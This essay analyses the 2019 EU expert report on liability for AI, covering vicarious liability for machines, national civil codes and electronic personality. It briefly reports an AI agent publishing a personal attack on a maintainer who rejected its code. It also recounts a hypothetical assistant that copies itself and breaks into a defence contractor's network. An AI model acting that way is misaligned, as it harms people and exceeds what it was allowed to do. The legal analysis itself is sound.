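# The 2019 EU Expert Group Report on Liability for Artificial Intelligence

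## The expert group and the liability rules it examined

*Liability for Artificial Intelligence and other emerging digital technologies* is a report on who should pay when AI or similar technology harms someone in the European Union. The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies, a panel appointed by the European Commission, published it on 21 November 2019. The report found that a person who uses a machine with some autonomy in place of a human helper should be liable for the harm it does to the same extent as for harm done by the helper. It also found that the law does not need to make the machine a legal person, because existing people and companies can and should bear the liability.

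### Mandate and method

In February 2017 the European Parliament adopted a resolution on robotics that asked the Commission to propose legislation on liability for robots and AI, and to consider a special legal status for robots as one option. The Commission set up the expert group in March 2018 with two formations. The Product Liability Directive formation advised on the EU's 1985 law on defective products. The New Technologies Formation had the job of checking liability law as a whole, and its members ("the experts" from here on) wrote the report.

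In its call for applications, the Commission asked the experts "whether and to what extent existing liability schemes are adapted" to AI, advanced robotics, connected devices and cybersecurity problems. Beyond compensation for victims, it asked whether the rules would help the new technologies spread by giving investors stability and users trust. The experts could suggest changes to national or EU law, but only to tort law, which covers compensation for harm even when the parties have no contract with each other. Their recommendations did not extend to contract law or product safety rules.

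The expert group had sixteen members from eleven European countries. Five came from Germany or Austria, where tort rules on liability for helpers are narrow. Some members had already taken positions on the questions before the group. The report cites work by two of them, Ryan Abbott on how to judge a computer's conduct and Ugo Pagallo on the legal status of AI systems.

The experts met ten times between June 2018 and May 2019. They compared national laws and worked through six use cases with technical specialists from each field: autonomous cars, smart homes, blockchain, autonomous healthcare applications, algorithmic decisions in finance and elsewhere, and drones. The report gives only its authors' views and is not Commission policy, though the headline of a law firm's notice published the same day, A&O Shearman's *European Commission Publishes Report on Liability for Artificial Intelligence*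 (2019), is easy to misread on this point. Geistfeld, Karner and colleagues, in the preface to a book that reprints the report, mention two later studies that the Commission asked for, both complete by November 2020. Three of the experts (Ernst Karner, Bernhard Koch and Christiane Wendehorst) worked on these studies, which quote the report repeatedly.

### Four ways to sue over a delivery robot

In one of the report's illustrations, a small delivery robot operated by a retailer injures a pedestrian on the street, and nobody knows why. The robot may have been defective from the start, the retailer may have failed to install an update, or an employee may have overloaded it. A hacker may have tampered with it, teenagers may have jumped on it, or a roof tile may have fallen off a nearby building. The experts use the example to discuss proof of causation, but it is also useful for distinguishing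 the four kinds of liability on which their proposals rest.

Fault liability, the default in Europe, requires that the defendant acted intentionally or without due care. The pedestrian might sue the retailer over the missing update. She would have to establish the duty of care (the conduct the law expects of a careful person in the retailer's position) and show that the retailer fell short of it and that this caused her injury. She could sue the employee on the same basis, or the hacker if she could find them. The experts say that a defendant who used a tool can be at fault in deciding to act at all, in deciding to use a tool, in choosing which tool to use, or in how they used and monitored it. A few countries, including Estonia and Hungary, presume fault unless the defendant disproves it.

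Under strict liability, the defendant pays because a certain risk has materialised, whether or not anyone was careless. The pedestrian would sue whoever the statute makes liable for that risk, most likely the retailer, and would need to prove only that the risk had injured her. Poland's rule for motor vehicles is typical. Under the current Civil Code (Dziennik Ustaw, 2026), the vehicle's possessor escapes liability only in a case of force majeure, or where the victim or an unrelated third party was solely to blame. Under such a rule, the retailer could still escape liability if the hacker or the teenagers were solely to blame. The pedestrian's main difficulty would be finding a strict liability rule that covers delivery robots. Many European countries have one for cars or aircraft, but hardly any had one for computers or software in 2019. The experts wanted strict liability for the operators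 of robots that move about in public.

Under product liability, the pedestrian would sue the producer over a defect in the robot. She would have to prove that the robot was less safe than people are entitled to expect and that this defect injured her, but not that the producer was careless. The law as it stood in 2019 could make her claim difficult in several ways. It was unclear whether software counted as a product. The producer was responsible for the robot as it was when it went on the market, so the regime did not cover a bad update a year later. In most member states, the producer could also argue that scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect.

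The pedestrian's remaining option is to sue the retailer over the employee who overloaded the robot. Vicarious liability makes one person, the principal, liable for harm done by another who acts for them, whom the report calls the "auxiliary". The pedestrian would have to show that the employee was doing the retailer's work and, in many countries, that the employee misbehaved. In the systems more generous to claimants, she would not have to show that the retailer itself did anything wrong.

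But the robot might steer into her even though the employee did everything right. Vicarious liability in its usual form covers human helpers, not robots. If the retailer was careful, no strict liability rule applies, and she cannot prove a defect, she may receive no compensation. The proposal on machines that replace helpers is meant for this kind of case.

### Vicarious liability in Austria, Germany and Poland

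The experts proposed that each country apply its existing rule on vicarious liability for human helpers to machines as well. They did not write a European rule, so much depends on the national rules, which vary a lot. In the simplest version of the case, a normally reliable employee carelessly overloads the robot once.

In Austria the pedestrian would probably lose against the retailer. Under § 1315 of the civil code (ABGB), a principal is liable for a helper only if the helper was unfit for the task, or was dangerous and the principal knew it. The wording in JUSLINE's *§ 1315 ABGB* (2025) has been in force since 1917. The Supreme Court (OGH) reads it narrowly. It held in OGH (1950) that a single lapse of attention does not make someone unfit, and in OGH (1956) that the victim has to prove the unfitness. A line of cases under OGH (1969) includes a claim over snow clearing and gritting in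 which the claimant had not alleged that the staff were habitually unfit or dangerous. More recent rulings in that line put the burden of proof on the victim whether the helper did something harmful or failed to do something necessary. The principal can be liable without having known that the helper was unfit, as the court held in OGH (1973), a case about a licensed electrician. But § 1315 does not help someone injured by a competent employee's single mistake, who can still sue the employee, though that may be worth little.

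German law starts from the opposite presumption. Under § 831 of the civil code (the BGB), in the English version on LawEuro (2021), a person who uses another to perform a task must compensate for damage that the other "unlawfully" causes. Rüfner (2012), in *§ 831 BGB und die Haftung für Hilfspersonen / Tatbestände der Gefährdungshaftung*, points out that the helper's act has to be unlawful but need not be culpable. A retailer is not liable, however, if it took due care in selecting the employee, and in providing equipment and supervision where the job called for them, or if the accident would have happened despite such care. Bezzenberger (2005), in *§ 831 I BGB Schadensersatz-Haftung für Verrichtungsgehilfen*, describes two presumptions, one that the principal was at fault and one that this fault caused the injury, and the principal can rebut either. § 831 therefore makes principals liable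 for their own fault, with the burden of proof reversed. Our pedestrian's claim would depend on the retailer's hiring and supervision records.

Poland has both approaches in one code, and the wording in force in 2026 still matches the report's description. Article 430 applies to a helper who works under the principal's direction and has to follow instructions, as an employee does. Even a principal who hired carefully is liable for harm caused by the helper's fault, so the pedestrian wins if she can show that the employee was at fault. Article 429 applies more broadly to anyone who entrusts a task to another. Under this article, the principal avoids liability by showing that they were not at fault in choosing the helper, or that they gave the job to a professional in that line of work. A retailer that had left the loading to a specialist logistics firm would therefore be in a much better position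 than one that used its own staff.

The same careless act therefore gives the victim no claim against the retailer in Austria, a claim the retailer may be able to defeat in Germany, and a good claim in Poland. Besides differences in what triggers liability, the comparative study by Geistfeld, Karner and colleagues covers differences in whose conduct a principal answers for, how the harm must relate to the task, and whether the victim can sue the helper directly.

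Contract law reduces the contrast for some victims. The German text *Außervertragliches Haftungsrecht* notes that under § 278 BGB a party to a contract bears the risk of a helper's misconduct and cannot be excused. Germany and Austria also let certain outsiders, such as a customer's family or guests, rely on a contract they never signed, which the experts describe as a workaround for deficiencies in tort law. A passer-by is not close enough to any contract to benefit and depends on tort law, the only part of the system that the experts had a mandate to improve.

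### The diagnosis

The experts concluded that Europe's existing liability regimes give victims of new technology "at least basic protection", and that courts could apply the old rules to it. But they worried that some victims would get too little compensation, or none. Legislators wrote many of these rules decades or centuries ago (Denmark's provision on vicarious liability dates from 1683) with human conduct and a single cause in mind.

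The report lists seven features of digital technology that strain liability rules. Three matter most for autonomous machines: autonomy, opacity and limited predictability. Autonomy makes it hard to attribute a system's actions to anyone's decision when the system works without supervision and alters its own algorithms as it learns. Opacity makes proof expensive. If a smoke detector stays silent because of bad wiring, an expert may be able to see the fault, but finding a firmware error requires analysing the code, and a system that has trained itself on outside data is harder still to analyse. A victim may have to pay for that work before knowing whether the claim is sound, and in most continental European countries must then convince the judge to near certainty. Limited predictability undermines the idea of fault, because it is difficult to call a retailer careless for not preventing what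 nobody could have foreseen.

The experts accept that each of these changes is gradual, but argue that together they are disruptive and can cause three problems. Victims may bear the loss even when someone else controlled the risk or profited from it. Litigation may be too expensive to be worth starting. And a person injured by a machine may receive less compensation than a person injured by a human doing the same job, which violates what the report calls functional equivalence.

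The report's legal analysis rests on statutes, case law and 27 short illustrations, most of them hypothetical. Its argument that the rules can leave gaps is persuasive because anyone can check it against the national codes. The experts did not try to count the people who had actually gone without compensation, and how often such gaps arise was an open question in 2019.

The report makes 34 findings, which include new duties of care, easier proof, data logging, compulsory insurance and compensation funds. The experts say that no single solution could suit every kind of risk. The report does not specify how to write its recommendations into EU or national law, as the law firm blog Inside Privacy observed at the time. The experts look first to strict liability, product liability and stricter duties of care. They suggest that extending vicarious liability to autonomous technology, by treating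 it like a human auxiliary, can often fill the remaining gaps.

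## Liability for technology that does a human helper's job

A business benefits from its employees' work, and the law holds it liable, to a varying extent, for the harm they do. It benefits just as much when it gives the same task to a machine, and the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies called the policy argument for treating the two cases equally "quite convincing". Wendehorst, one of the experts, warns in *Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, a book chapter written mostly in 2021, that parties could otherwise escape liability by giving a job to a machine instead of a person.

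Strict liability needs some special danger to justify it, but this argument applies even if the machine is no more dangerous than the person. Two hospitals, one using surgeons and the other using robots, might have operations go wrong equally often. If only the first has to compensate its patients, the second has lower costs simply because its patients bear their own losses. The experts also mention a precedent in the Roman rules on an owner's liability for the wrongs of a slave, whom the law treated as property.

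One objection is that the operator may already have taken every precaution. *Liability and Emerging Digital Technologies* (Montagnani and Cavallo, 2021), co-written by another member of the group, gives this objection some force. It argues that liability rules should compensate victims but also give incentives to whoever is best placed to take precautions, and a hospital that has already taken every precaution cannot take more. But the hospital still decides whether to use the robot, and will probably decide more carefully if it pays for the injuries. It can also insure against them more easily than a patient can.

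Finding 18 states the argument as a rule for autonomous systems "used in a way functionally equivalent to the employment of human auxiliaries". For these systems, the operator's liability "should correspond to the otherwise existing vicarious liability regime" for human helpers, which a country could extend directly or by analogy. Karner and Koch, who drafted the European part of the comparative study by Geistfeld and colleagues, also discuss the question of analogy. Under the finding, a victim gets only as much as she would have got if a person had done the job, which in some countries is very little.

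### The surgical robot

The experts' main example is a hospital that uses an AI-driven surgical robot. The hospital and its staff have complied with every possible duty of care, but the robot malfunctions in a way nobody could have foreseen and harms a patient. In Illustration 3, the experts add that the malfunction is unrelated to the condition in which the robot was shipped.

These details rule out the patient's other claims in tort. She cannot sue the hospital for fault because it was careful. Product liability, as it stood in 2019, does not apply because the malfunction did not stem from the robot's original condition. The experts also doubted that strict liability was appropriate for stationary robots. That leaves vicarious liability. The experts say that the hospital would be liable under national rules for comparable misconduct by a doctor it employed, and that it would be inconsistent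 to leave the robot's patient with nothing.

The comparison is a bit loose, however, because the doctor in the example misbehaved, while the robot malfunctioned in a way nobody could foresee. A closer human equivalent might be a surgeon who has a first seizure during an operation. Where vicarious liability requires misconduct by the helper, the hospital would probably not be liable for that. Whether the robot's failure is more like carelessness or a seizure depends on what the law counts as misconduct by a machine.

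### What counts as misconduct by a machine

The experts saw this difficulty, especially for countries that treat vicarious liability as a variant of fault liability. Their answer, in finding 19, is that a court should primarily hold the machine to the standard it would apply to a human helper. Once the technology outperforms people at preventing harm, the court should compare it with similar technology on the market that the operator could be expected to use.

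Illustration 13 applies this to the length of a surgical cut. The experts give no measurements, so these are invented. Suppose a competent surgeon would make a 10 cm cut and the best robots on the market would make a 6 cm cut. If the hospital's robot makes a 20 cm cut, the experts think it is easy to establish misconduct. If it makes an 8 cm cut, it has done better than the surgeon but worse than the best robots. Courts would then have to decide whether the hospital should have bought a better robot, and the experts would have them treat this like a complaint about an outdated X-ray machine or too few doctors.

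The experts write that they discussed the benchmark in some depth without reaching a final conclusion, and that this answer "seemed" the most convincing. The list of key findings omits that reservation.

The idea draws heavily on *The Reasonable Computer* (2018), an article by group member Ryan Abbott. The title plays on the "reasonable person", the imaginary careful person to whom courts compare a defendant. Abbott argued that once computers are safer than people, courts should judge even human defendants by what a computer would have done. The experts did not propose to hold human surgeons to the standard of robots. They cite the article twice, once when saying that the law should at least not discourage the use of machines that are safer than people, and once for the comparison with other available technology.

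A performance benchmark helps victims because they don't need to explain what went wrong inside the software, which may be the most expensive part of a case about AI. The patient with the 20 cm cut could rely on the accepted range for a surgical cut, but there is perhaps no such range for how an AI system should negotiate with a supplier. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, suggest looking instead at the system's own features, treating its pursuit of goals as a proxy for intent, its predictions as a proxy for foresight, and its safety architecture as a proxy for a standard of care. They aim to trace blame back to developers, deployers and users, whereas under finding 19 a court would first ask whether the machine did the job well enough.

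### The same robot in three countries

Replacing "helper" with "robot" in the Austrian, German and Polish provisions gives three different results. These are all inferences from the codes, because the experts did not apply any national code to the robot case.

In Germany the hospital would probably not be liable in tort. The patient would not have to show that the robot was at fault, but § 831 excuses a principal who took due care. To make the patient's case compelling, the experts supposed that the hospital had taken all possible care, which would give it a defence in Germany.

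This is hard to reconcile with Illustration 12, where the experts write that the hospital should be liable "in any case" under finding 18. Illustration 3 is easier to defend because its comparison is with a doctor for whose misconduct the hospital is liable under national law, so it assumes a country with such a rule. For the result in Illustration 12 to hold everywhere, Germany would have to change § 831 itself, and finding 18 leaves that provision unchanged. Changing it only for machines would put a patient treated by a robot in a better position than one treated by a surgeon, so the two would still not be treated equivalently.

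The Austrian result is harder to predict. A single lapse does not make a helper unfit under § 1315, so the patient loses if the malfunction counts as one. She could argue that a software flaw differs from a moment's inattention because the robot may well repeat the error in the same circumstances, and that this makes it unfit even if the hospital could not have known. Wendehorst gives her some support by describing liability for unfit helpers as, on closer examination, a form of liability for defects or poor performance.

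Polish law is the best of the three for the patient. A robot that works to the hospital's instructions seems to count as a subordinate under Article 430, so the hospital could not defend itself by showing that it chose the robot carefully. The patient would still need to show something equivalent to fault, and under finding 19 a cut twice as long as a surgeon's would be enough.

Contract law may help the German patient, because careful selection is no defence under § 278 if she has a contract with the hospital. A court would still have to accept that a robot can count as a helper, since this provision is also about people. The experts doubt that surgical robots need strict liability, partly because contracts protect patients. But they also point out that contractual claims are usually subject to limits, and that some countries make victims choose between contract and tort.

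### When machines outperform people

Finding 16 covers the operator's own conduct. Operators should have to choose the right system for the task and for their own skills, monitor it, and maintain it. In one illustration, an airline buys a plane whose new autopilot software can, in very exceptional circumstances, cause a crash unless the pilot disables it. The airline has to familiarise itself with the feature, monitor the plane, and make sure its pilots receive training and exchange information about the software. An airline that fails to do this may be liable for fault.

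These duties also affect liability under finding 19. In the case of the 8 cm cut, the hospital's liability depends on whether it should have bought a better robot. The patient could bring that claim under finding 16 without mentioning vicarious liability. As machines improve, the rule for helpers therefore seems to move closer to ordinary fault liability, which the experts wanted it to complement.

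How close it gets depends on a point that the experts left open. Suppose the hospital owns one of the best robots, which normally makes a 6 cm cut but one day makes a 9 cm cut (these numbers are also invented). The hospital chose well, and the robot still did better than a surgeon. If the hospital is responsible only for its choice of system, the patient gets no compensation. But finding 19 is about the machine's performance, and 9 cm is worse than comparable robots achieve. If performance is the test, the operator's duty of care only determines which robots to compare with, and the hospital is liable for a malfunction it could not have prevented. This second reading fits Illustration 12 much better, though the discussion of Illustration 13 points towards the first. A legislature adopting the rule would have to choose between them.

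Victims might not lose much even if the rule did depend only on fault. The experts observe that courts in many countries have already raised duties of care so far that fault liability is difficult to distinguish from strict liability.

It is less clear what the duties should involve for AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks with little human involvement. The duty to monitor may be the hardest to fulfil. Kolt (2025) warns in *Governing AI Agents* that monitoring might not be effective for agents that make uninterpretable decisions at unprecedented speed and scale. Mayrhofer notes in *Enterprise Liability for Human-AI-Decisions* that a principal's duties can be difficult to identify when people and AI make decisions together, and draws on non-legal AI research to help identify them. The same difficulty matters in surgery, where a surgeon and a robot may well operate together.

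US law has close counterparts to the duties of choice and monitoring. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, explain that a principal can be liable for negligently selecting or supervising an agent, as well as vicariously for what the agent does. If an AI agent picks other agents to do parts of its job, they think a claim over that choice is more likely to succeed as a negligent supervision claim than as a negligent selection claim.

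### Which machines, and whose helpers

The report contains no test for when a use of technology is "functionally equivalent" to employing a person. The executive summary refers to technology with "a certain degree of autonomy", which helps with easy cases because it covers a robot that performs operations but not a scalpel. A lift does the work of someone carrying boxes upstairs but makes no significant decisions.

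*Employer's Vicarious Liability for Damage Caused by an AI Worker* (Gredka-Ligarska, 2025) examines whether vicarious liability is the best rule for autonomous systems that employers use to achieve goals that only human workers could previously achieve. Achieving such goals would be a workable definition of functional equivalence for now, but it would not cover a filter that checks a billion online posts a day, because no human workforce ever did that job. The definition may also become harder to apply over time. After a few decades of robotic surgery, it could be hard to say how long a surgeon's cut would have been, and the human benchmark in finding 19 would be guesswork.

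The comparison with a human helper also limits the kinds of harm the rule covers. Wendehorst thinks extending vicarious liability could help people whose fundamental rights an AI system infringes, for example through discrimination, but only if there would be a basis for holding the hypothetical human helper liable.

It may also be unclear what sort of human the machine replaces. Someone who buys a robot lawnmower might otherwise have employed a gardener or hired a gardening firm. The distinction matters a great deal under the Polish code, which is much less strict with a principal who uses a professional firm. Finding 18 uses the word "employment", which suggests a comparison with the employed gardener, but the experts do not discuss the choice.

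The experts also do not say who the principal is when several parties run the same machine. A hospital may decide when to use a surgical robot while the manufacturer keeps changing its software remotely. The experts have a rule for choosing between such operators, but they wrote it for strict liability. Finding 18 attaches liability to "making use of the technology", which most naturally means the hospital. But if the principal is the person whose instructions the helper follows, as in Article 430 of the Polish code, the manufacturer could be a principal too.

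### Employees, contractors and AI agents

With AI agents, it matters more what kind of human the machine replaces, and the answer can reverse the experts' result. In US law, someone who specifies only the result and leaves the method to the other party has hired an independent contractor, and is generally not liable for the contractor's methods. *Acting with AI* (Yao 2026) applies this test to a user who gives an AI agent a goal and lets it work out the steps. Yao compares an agent that then departs from the user's goal altogether to an employee on a "frolic", a substantial departure from the job for which the employer is not liable. In that case the user is no longer vicariously liable, and the developer is strictly liable for a defective design.

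One of Yao's cases shows how much this differs from finding 18. In February 2026 a software maintainer reported that an AI agent had published a blog post attacking him personally after its code was rejected. Its operator had told it to find bugs, respond to activity on the coding platform and write blog posts, and reportedly did not review this one. In Yao's view, the operator's share of the blame depends on how far they knowingly let the agent act alone and whether they disregarded signs of trouble, and the developer or deployer may bear the main responsibility. Finding 18 would instead suggest comparing the agent with an employee who wrote the post. In a country with a generous rule, an employer would probably be liable for that employee's defamatory post, so the operator should be liable for the agent's.

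The experts' approach looks better for third parties in this situation. It makes sense to release an employer when an employee goes off on a frolic, because the employee is pursuing their own purposes and the victim can sue them, whereas nobody can sue the agent. Yao leaves the victim a claim against the developer, but a user should not be able to reduce their own liability just by giving the agent more freedom. Yao partly deals with this by counting it against the user if they knowingly gave the agent broad autonomy.

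*A Theory of Vicarious Liability for Autonomous-Machine-Caused Harm*, an article in the Osgoode Hall Law Journal, supports vicarious liability for people and companies that deploy autonomous machines. This is close to finding 18, but the experts extend the existing rule, while the article places the machines in a new legal category, as legal agents without legal personhood.

The experts use "functional equivalence" to compare a victim harmed by a machine with one harmed by a person. *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) instead uses the phrase for its proposal that, when nobody can separate the human contribution to a result from the AI's, the law should treat the two alike in assigning rights and responsibility.

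Mukherjee and Chang consider an employer's vicarious liability "an awkward fit" for AI, since an AI system is not legally an employee or an agent and the employer may lack control over it. This is a fair description of current US doctrine, but a weaker objection to the experts, who proposed extending the rule because it covers only people. Mukherjee and Chang suggest that high-impact uses may call for strict liability for developers and wider liability for organisations that deploy AI, with a reduction for those that can show good practice in testing, monitoring and oversight. The hospital in Illustration 12 would be a strong candidate for that reduction. Under the experts' proposal, its care would not affect its liability in Poland but would be a complete defence in Germany.

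## Whether autonomous systems should be legal persons

Finding 18 of the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies would make the operator pay for a machine's mistakes. Another possibility is to make the machine itself pay. Electronic personality would give an autonomous system some form of legal personhood, the ability to hold rights or obligations in its own name, as a company does. Victims could then sue the system. The experts decided in finding 8 that liability law does not need electronic personality.

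### Parliament's proposal and the open letter

The Expert Group was responding to an idea in the European Parliament's resolution of 16 February 2017, *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*. Parliament reasoned that the more autonomous robots become, the less they are simple tools, and that the traditional rules would not identify who should pay when a robot makes its own decisions. It listed six options for the Commission to study. The last was a legal status "in the long run" that would make at least the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause".

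Parliament's suggestion of legal personality for robots was very tentative. It asked the Commission only to "explore, analyse and consider" the options, which also included compulsory insurance, compensation funds and a register linking each robot to its fund. The same resolution accepted that responsibility must lie with a human for the time being. It also insisted that, except in cases of property damage, the law should not restrict compensation just because a machine caused the harm. That principle is hard to reconcile with making a robot liable if it can pay only what is in its own fund.

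The proposal still caused an outcry. According to RENFORCE Blog's *Legal Status of Robots* (2018), Nathalie Nevejans, a French law lecturer, wrote an open letter to the Commission in March 2018, and 257 people had signed it by June. Cuddy (2018) reported in *Robot rights violate human rights, experts warn EU* that the letter called the new status "ideological and nonsensical and non-pragmatic".

UP Magazine's *Is there any legal liability for robots?* has the full text. The signatories rejected the claim that it would be impossible to prove who was liable for harm caused by a robot, and attributed it to an exaggerated view of what robots can do. They also argued against using the existing models of legal personhood. If a robot's legal status were modelled on a human being's, the robot would acquire human rights. The company model requires humans to represent and direct the legal person, and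 a robot has no such humans. The trust model would still require a human trustee.

The point about proof matters most for liability, because victims who can already sue someone do not need an electronic person to sue. Kate Darling, a robot ethics expert who was not involved in the letter, made a similar point when she told Gizmodo that cats make autonomous decisions too, but nobody holds them legally responsible. The objections about legal models are weaker, because lawmakers can choose which rights a legal person has and could require humans to represent a robot.

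Some signatories had milder objections. One, who wrote the RENFORCE Blog post, signed after a seminar in Utrecht, having concluded that Parliament should have drafted the paragraph more cautiously. A speaker at the seminar had asked whether the EU even had the power to make robots legal persons.

### The experts' argument

The experts mention that electronic personality may raise ethical issues, but their argument is mainly practical. They claim that the harm caused by even fully autonomous technology generally comes from risks that the law can attribute to existing people or companies. When it does not, they think new laws directed at individuals are a better response than a new kind of legal person.

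The law can attribute a risk to someone without making them pay for the resulting harm. The careful German hospital with the surgical robot chose the robot and benefits from it, but is probably not liable under § 831. Rejecting electronic personality does not help its patient unless lawmakers also change the rules on who is liable. The executive summary partly reflects this. It states that the harm "can and should be attributable to existing persons or bodies", and the "should" is a recommendation to lawmakers.

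The report also argues that, although a legal person could in theory have obligations and no rights, suing a machine that owns nothing would be pointless because damages come out of the defendant's assets. Someone would have to give the machine funds, and since victims could not get more than it had, this would amount to a cap on liability.

The experts draw on experience with companies, which are already legal persons. When a company cannot pay, creditors try to persuade a court to "pierce the corporate veil" and make its owners pay. The experts expect victims to try "piercing the electronic veil" in the same way. They add that a machine's liability would mean little unless the machine could acquire assets on its own, so lawmakers would first have to settle how it could own property and make contracts.

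### A car that is liable for itself

Illustration 5 describes a fully autonomous car that is liable for accidents in place of its operator. Victims would be compensated only if someone insured the car or provided it with assets, and the experts ask who would do either.

Suppose an autonomous car with legal personality causes €3 million of harm in an accident (the figures are invented). If the car has only €1 million, the victims have a strong incentive to seek the other €2 million from whoever benefits from the car. If the courts allow this, the operator is liable despite the car's personality, and if they don't, the victims bear the loss. If the car has the full €3 million, the victims get what they would have got under existing liability and insurance rules. Someone, most likely the operator, still had to provide that money, so the experts call the car's personality in this case "a mere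 formality".

This seems right for cars, where strict liability and compulsory insurance are already common. It is less obvious for the German hospital's patient, who could be much better off if the robot had its own funds. She would benefit because the law had made someone liable without fault and ensured there was money to pay her, but lawmakers could do both by making the hospital strictly liable and requiring it to insure.

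The experts also assume that a cap on liability is a drawback. Parliament's list included limited liability for manufacturers, owners and users who pay into a compensation fund, and a cap might well encourage useful technology that would otherwise be too risky to sell. But again, lawmakers can cap the operator's liability if they want to, as some strict liability statutes already do.

The report concludes that there is "currently" no need for electronic personality. It considers only liability and takes no position on the future of company law, such as whether an AI could sit on a board. Finding 8 keeps the restriction to liability but omits "currently", and the executive summary omits both limits.

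### Registered machines with their own capital

Two legal scholars, Bertolini and Episcopo, criticised finding 8 in 2021 as too general and insufficiently justified, and explained their view more fully in *Robots and AI as Legal Subjects?* (2022). They agree with the experts that machines are things and that nothing about how machines work requires the law to treat them as persons. But the law gives companies personality because it is useful, even though companies are not people, and Bertolini and Episcopo think it could be useful for some classes of technology too.

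Under this scheme, the machine would have to be on a public register and have a minimum amount of capital, and perhaps insurance. The people and companies that build and operate it could own shares in it, receive part of its earnings and bear its liabilities in proportion to their shares. The machine's earnings would add to the money available for claims. Victims would benefit mainly from knowing whom to sue. After a crash involving a driverless car, a victim might otherwise have to choose among the manufacturer, a company providing a remote service, the owner and the person in the driver's seat, and might end up suing whichever of them had the least money.

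The scheme still faces the dilemma. The minimum capital may be too low for a serious accident, and if insurance makes up the difference, it is the insurance that protects the victim. Bertolini and Episcopo concede most of this, writing that personality would "mainly serve as a liability capping method" and would not necessarily change who bears the cost, and that insurance or a simple cap on damages could achieve the same. They also say that if a robot charged fees to build up its funds, the fees would only be a tax on its users.

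The remaining advantage of legal personhood is that the victim has one clear defendant. But lawmakers could also provide one by requiring a human or corporate operator to register and insure, making that operator liable to the victim, and letting it recover from the other parties afterwards. With a separate entity, the owners also agree in advance how to share the losses, and the entity's money is safe if the operator goes bankrupt. The parties can already get both benefits by setting up an ordinary company to own the robot.

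Another of their examples, a software agent that trades on capital markets, is more promising. A register could show what the agent may do and whom it represents. This would help the people who deal with the agent, but that is a different problem from compensating an injured stranger, and the experts were looking only at liability.

Bertolini and Episcopo's charge that the rejection was too general is partly right. The experts qualified it with "currently" and "generally", and said that personality would make sense only if it helped the law deal with the new technologies, so they were not rejecting it on principle. But finding 8 covers every autonomous system, and the experts illustrate it only with a car. Bertolini and Episcopo would have liked them to examine each class of technology separately. Still, since Bertolini and Episcopo themselves say that the best tool depends on circumstances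 such as market size, it seems reasonable to start with an insured operator and ask anyone who wants a new legal person to show what it would add.

### Corporations run by AI

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) is probably the most developed recent attempt to show this. It opens with a story about someone who lets an AI assistant speed up their home internet. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself and brings in AI agents built on other companies' models. Three months later, federal agents arrive because the home network has been using a defence contractor's network. Some of the AI agents no longer exist, and nobody can say which one was responsible.

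Arbel and colleagues propose the "A-corp", a corporation that humans own and AI systems run. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued. An AI system would need a digital certificate to act for the A-corp, and a registry would link the certificate to the owners. They think the law should eventually require AI agents that act in public to do so through an A-corp, partly because a pedestrian cannot check before an accident whether the other side can pay for the injury.

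The A-corp would pay damages from its own assets, and by default its owners would lose no more than their stake. Arbel and colleagues expect existing doctrines, including veil piercing, to make the owners liable in many cases where a human could have prevented the harm. The experts predicted much the same about veil piercing, but saw it as a sign that electronic personality would not work. A victim would still go uncompensated if the A-corp had little money and its owner had done nothing wrong. Arbel and colleagues would consider unlimited liability for owners if experience showed a need for it.

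The experts did not consider whether being liable could make an AI system itself more careful. The car in Illustration 5 would drive the same way whether it or its operator paid damages. But a capable AI agent needs money and computing power to pursue its goals, and paying damages would leave it with less of both. Arbel and colleagues argue that such an agent would take precautions to protect its assets, even if no human was supervising it and whether or not it was conscious. If so, legal personality could prevent some accidents, and would be more than a formality even when there were sufficient funds to cover damages.

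This is the best reply to the experts' dilemma, but it depends on the AI keeping control of the money. Arbel and colleagues admit in a footnote that an owner whose goals differ from the AI's might take out all the assets as dividends and close the A-corp. They suggest that the owner of a successful A-corp might prefer to let the AI spend some of the money on its own goals, as a kind of salary. An owner who expected a large claim would have much less reason to leave the money in the A-corp.

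Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank raises a further problem in an abstract on Legal Theory Blog, *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026). Because AI entities cost almost nothing to create, owners can split their business into many small ones. Suppose a company has 100 delivery robots and €10 million. A pedestrian with a €3 million claim can recover the full amount. If each robot is a legal person with €100,000, she can recover only €100,000, although the robots together still hold €10 million. Minimum capital requirements, which Bertolini and Episcopo rely on, do little to prevent this. The registry for A-corps would at least make it easier to detect.

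Zucca also points out that many AI entities may run on the same model, so a single defect could make all of them cause harm at once. Pooling the risk no longer works in that case. The model developer's incentives then matter most, but in Zucca's view the developer bears only a small part of the cost under current rules.

### Agents without an owner

The experts' claim that someone is generally responsible looks weakest when an AI agent has no operator, or none that anyone can find. The Law Commission of England and Wales, which advises on law reform, raised the idea of legal personality for AI in its discussion paper *AI and the Law* (2025). Legal Cheek (2025) quotes the Commission on the possibility that "no natural or legal person is liable" for what an AI system does. According to Legal Futures' *Law Commission raises “radical” option of granting AI legal personality*, the Commission thought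 it "not clear presently" that any system was advanced enough to be a legal person, but expected lawmakers to consider the option increasingly. Compensation, though, depends less on how advanced a system is than on whether someone behind it can pay.

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) argues that legal personality could help with agents that support themselves and have no identifiable owner. It compares them to ships, which authorities can arrest and a claimant can sue directly, because the owners are often far away and hard to hold accountable. The comparison is helpful, but a ship is valuable and cannot easily leave once arrested, while an AI agent may own nothing that a court can reach. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) warns of "empty remedies against assetless AI defendants" and mentions compulsory insurance as a possible safeguard. An agent without an owner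 would have to take out the insurance itself.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes to keep such agents out of circulation. Every obligation would belong to an existing legal person, and an agent with unclear ownership could not register. An agent that lost its owner would lose its authority when its credentials expired, and every system in the scheme would then refuse to deal with it. The paper leaves open whether the law should recognise such an agent as a person. Anyone the agent had already injured would still need compensation. A compensation fund, which both Parliament and the experts suggested for other cases, could pay them even if the agent had no money.

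## Strict liability, product liability and what EU lawmakers adopted

The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies looked first to strict liability and product liability, and used vicarious liability mainly to fill gaps. EU lawmakers have since concentrated on strict and product liability and on making fault easier to prove. They have left liability for human and non-human helpers to the member states.

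### Machines that move in public spaces

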